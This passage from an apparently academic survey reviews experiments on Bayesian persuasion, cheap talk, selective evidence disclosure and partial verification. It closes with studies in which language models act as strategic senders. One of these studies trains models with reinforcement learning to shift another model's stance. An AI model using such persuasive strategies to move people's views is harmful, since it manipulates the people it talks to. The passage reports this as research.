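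With sliders, however, senders could make tiny adjustments, and indifference predicts that compliance would jump to 100 per cent just above 1/2. It rose slowly instead. The quantal response model describes this pattern. If a correct guess is worth 1 and the posterior probability of red is q, the model gives the probability of guessing red as

1 / (1 + e^(−λ(2q − 1))),

where a higher λ means fewer mistakes. The probability is 1/2 at q = 1/2, whatever λ is. Fréchette and colleagues estimate λ at 1.68 for receivers with full commitment and unverifiable messages, which implies that they guess red 64 per cent of the time at a posterior of 2/3 and 84 per cent of the time when the ball is certainly red.

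"Noise" may be the wrong word for this, because most people followed fairly stable thresholds. If half of a group switched to guessing red at a posterior below 1/2 and the other half at one above it, the group would also comply half the time at 1/2, even if nobody chose randomly. Fréchette and colleagues tested one kind of random choice, in which people guess red with a probability equal to the posterior. Individual thresholds fitted the choices of about 83 per cent of receivers better than this rule did.

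Errors in updating could produce different thresholds. For example, a conservative receiver would still think blue more likely when the correct posterior was 1/2, and would refuse. The effect of the message's colour also suggests that some receivers were not using the strategy properly. But Au and Li's receivers had no updating to do and still complied only about half the time, so the result can occur without such errors.

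Resentment might also play a role. At even odds, a receiver expects to lose nothing by refusing, while the sender loses the whole prize, so even a slight grudge against a sender who chose an uninformative strategy could lead the receiver to refuse. Nguyen suspected that some receivers were punishing senders for this. Receivers in Au and Li's fixed pairs also have a selfish reason to punish, because refusing now might bring better information in the next round. Random rematching largely removes that reason in the other two experiments. An experiment in which a computer chose the strategy would leave receivers with nobody to punish, which would help separate resentment from indifference.

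The best-supported account is that receivers are indifferent at exactly 1/2 and that thresholds vary from person to person. Resentment could add to the refusals at 1/2, but it poorly explains why some receivers guess blue and forfeit their own $2 when the ball is almost certainly red.

### Competition, selective evidence and partial checks

Some experiments have found behaviour closer to the standard model. Fréchette and colleagues describe one by Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov (2019), which used a very simple design that builds part of the equilibrium behaviour into the task. Senders' strategies were close to equilibrium on average, and senders extracted more from receivers by designing information than by offering money. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) reports strong support for the theory in a treatment with one sender, who used a noisy strategy that the receiver followed.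 When a second sender could add public information after the first, the two together revealed more than the single sender.

Degan, Li and Xie (2023) study selective disclosure of evidence, where the receiver has to allow for what the sender may have left out. Their experiment uses a simplified version of a model by Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, in which a researcher who wants an evaluator's approval can use private information to choose a favourable sample. When presenting the project, Xie (2018) asked whether evaluators would predict the resulting bias and correct for it. An earlier version of the paper, *Persuasion Bias in Science*, reports that researchers manipulated the sample much as the theory predicts, but evaluators' behaviour differed significantly from the predictions.

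In theory, the power to manipulate can hurt a researcher, because an evaluator who expects manipulation becomes harder to convince. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports that researchers in the experiment always benefited from this power, as one would expect if evaluators corrected too little for the bias. This is a reason for caution about the equilibria with hidden tests described earlier, which rely on receivers discounting favourable results by the right amount.

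In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2018), an informed sender made a two-part claim, only one part of which could be checked. Receivers were more likely to see the sender's best evidence when the sender, rather than the receiver, chose which part to verify, but their payoffs did not differ significantly between the two versions.

### Language models as senders and receivers

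Researchers have also put language models in the sender's role, so far without real commitment. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, used Crawford and Sobel's uniform-quadratic game, in which the sender wants a response b higher than the receiver does. They collected 39,569 messages from eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On a scale where 1 means messages reveal the state fully, the best cheap-talk equilibrium scores 0.53 when b is 0.01 and 0.18 when b is 0.12. The models averaged 0.96 and 0.82, excluding Llama-3.3-70B, whose messages too often broke the required format. The models typically stated the true state plus b, so a receiver who knew the pattern could subtract b to recover the state.

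Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of messages, depending on the model, while the other models almost never did. The receiver was a statistical program fitted to each model's messages, so it learned the strategy from data, much as a receiver could by counting past cases. But each model saw the state before choosing its message and had not fixed a strategy in advance, so the results concern cheap talk. The researchers chose that game because they think such advisers cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify.

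Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, base their experiments on Bayesian persuasion. Senders such as DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to change the stance of a small Llama model on claims from four collections of debates. Stronger models shifted its stance further, and reinforcement learning made a sender with 3 billion parameters comparably persuasive to much larger ones. Forty-five people reviewed 149 conversations to check whether the Llama model was a reasonable stand-in for a person, and Cheng and You conclude that its changes of view were sensible in direction and size. In training, however, the sender learns the state before it writes, and the receiver sees the message but no binding rule that produced it. The study therefore measures how persuasive the models are, but does not test whether they could choose a good strategy to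 commit to or correctly interpret someone else's.
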